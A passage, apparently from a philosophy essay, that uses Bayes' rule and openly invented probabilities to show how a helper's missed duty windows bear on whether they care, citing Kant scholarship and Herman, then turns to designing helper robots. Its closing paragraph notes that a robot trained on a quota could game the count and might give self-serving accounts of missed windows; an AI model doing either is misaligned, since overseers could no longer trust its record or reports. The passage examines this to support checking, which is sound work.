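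The following calculation uses invented probabilities. Suppose an observer is 60 percent confident that a helper cares about the residents. In any three-month period, a caring helper has a 10 percent chance of missing at least one window, and an uncaring helper has a 20 percent chance. Write $C$ for "the helper cares" and $M$ for "the helper misses a window in this period". By Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence,

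$$P(C \mid M)=\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.2}=\frac{0.06}{0.14}\approx 0.43.$$

The observer's confidence falls from 60 to 43 percent. The next table compares this drop with the effects of other things the observer might learn, starting from 60 percent each time. The probabilities in the middle two columns are invented.

| What the observer learns | Chance if the helper cares | Chance if not | New confidence that the helper cares |
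|---|---|---|---|
| They missed a window, reason unknown | 10% | 20% | 43% |
| They missed no window | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| They missed a window to nurse a friend | 4% | 1% | 86% |
| They missed a window although their pay depended on the quota | 10% | 5% | 75% |

The reason a helper missed a window can matter more than the miss itself. On these figures, an observer who learns that Nora spent four days nursing a friend should think better of her than before, because uncaring people rarely do that.

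The last row assumes that uncaring helpers take more care to meet the quota when their pay depends on it, while caring helpers still miss an occasional window for good reasons. A breach is then slight evidence that the helper cares, so an association that pays people according to the log can no longer rely on it to find out who cares.

A breach also changes the observer's confidence faster than compliance does. If the periods are independent, four consecutive periods with an unexplained breach reduce that confidence from 60 percent to about 9 percent, while raising it above 90 percent takes sixteen periods, or four years, without a breach. These results depend on the figures chosen, and the periods may not be independent, since a long illness could cause breaches in several of them.

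The asymmetry is plausible. *Kant on the Normativity of Obligatory Ends* (2023) argues that observers can sometimes be reasonably certain that a person has not made beneficence her end, but would need access to her deliberations to be confident that she has.

The same paper describes Joe, who regularly gives large sums to preserve works of art. During a museum fire he could safely carry out a Van Gogh, but he leaves it to burn because he doesn't want his name in the newspapers. Despite his donations, we would doubt that preserving art was ever his end. Likewise, if Victor left a child to drown on one of his free days, we would learn more about him from that than from ten years of his helping on Mondays and Thursdays.

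### What each use requires of an AI system's designers

A designer who treats the quota as the definition of the duty has the least to build: a list of qualifying errands, a counter and a way for the robot to find someone to help before a forced day ends. The designer must then make all the moral judgements when writing the list, because the robot has no wider duty to correct a mistake in it. At best, the robot would behave like Victor.

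A designer who uses the quota as a floor must also implement the wider duty. The robot has to compare urgent needs, notice residents who haven't asked for anything, and recognise when its help is unwelcome. It might also need to represent why it is acting, as Olson's logic of maxims does. The counter can then serve as a backup that detects long periods of neglect.

A designer can test whether residents' needs guide a robot's choices without deciding whether the robot can care about anyone. Herman argues that courts and corporations can have motives without having a psychology, if values such as fairness guide their activity. An institution can be negligent if its procedures shut out information that bears on its duties. She doesn't discuss machines, but a designer could apply her idea by, for example, keeping the number of requests the same and changing which resident is in the most trouble.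 The robot is responding to need in at least this respect only if it then goes to a different door instead of still fetching the newspaper.

The quota can serve as evidence only if the designer doesn't train the robot to meet it. Training on the count would teach a robot to avoid missed windows whether it responds to need or only to the log, so a clean record would no longer distinguish the two. The designer also has to record what the robot was doing during each missed window and check this against something other than the robot's own explanation. Nora's friend can confirm where Nora was, and the designer should have similar confirmation when a robot claims to have spent four days on something more urgent.
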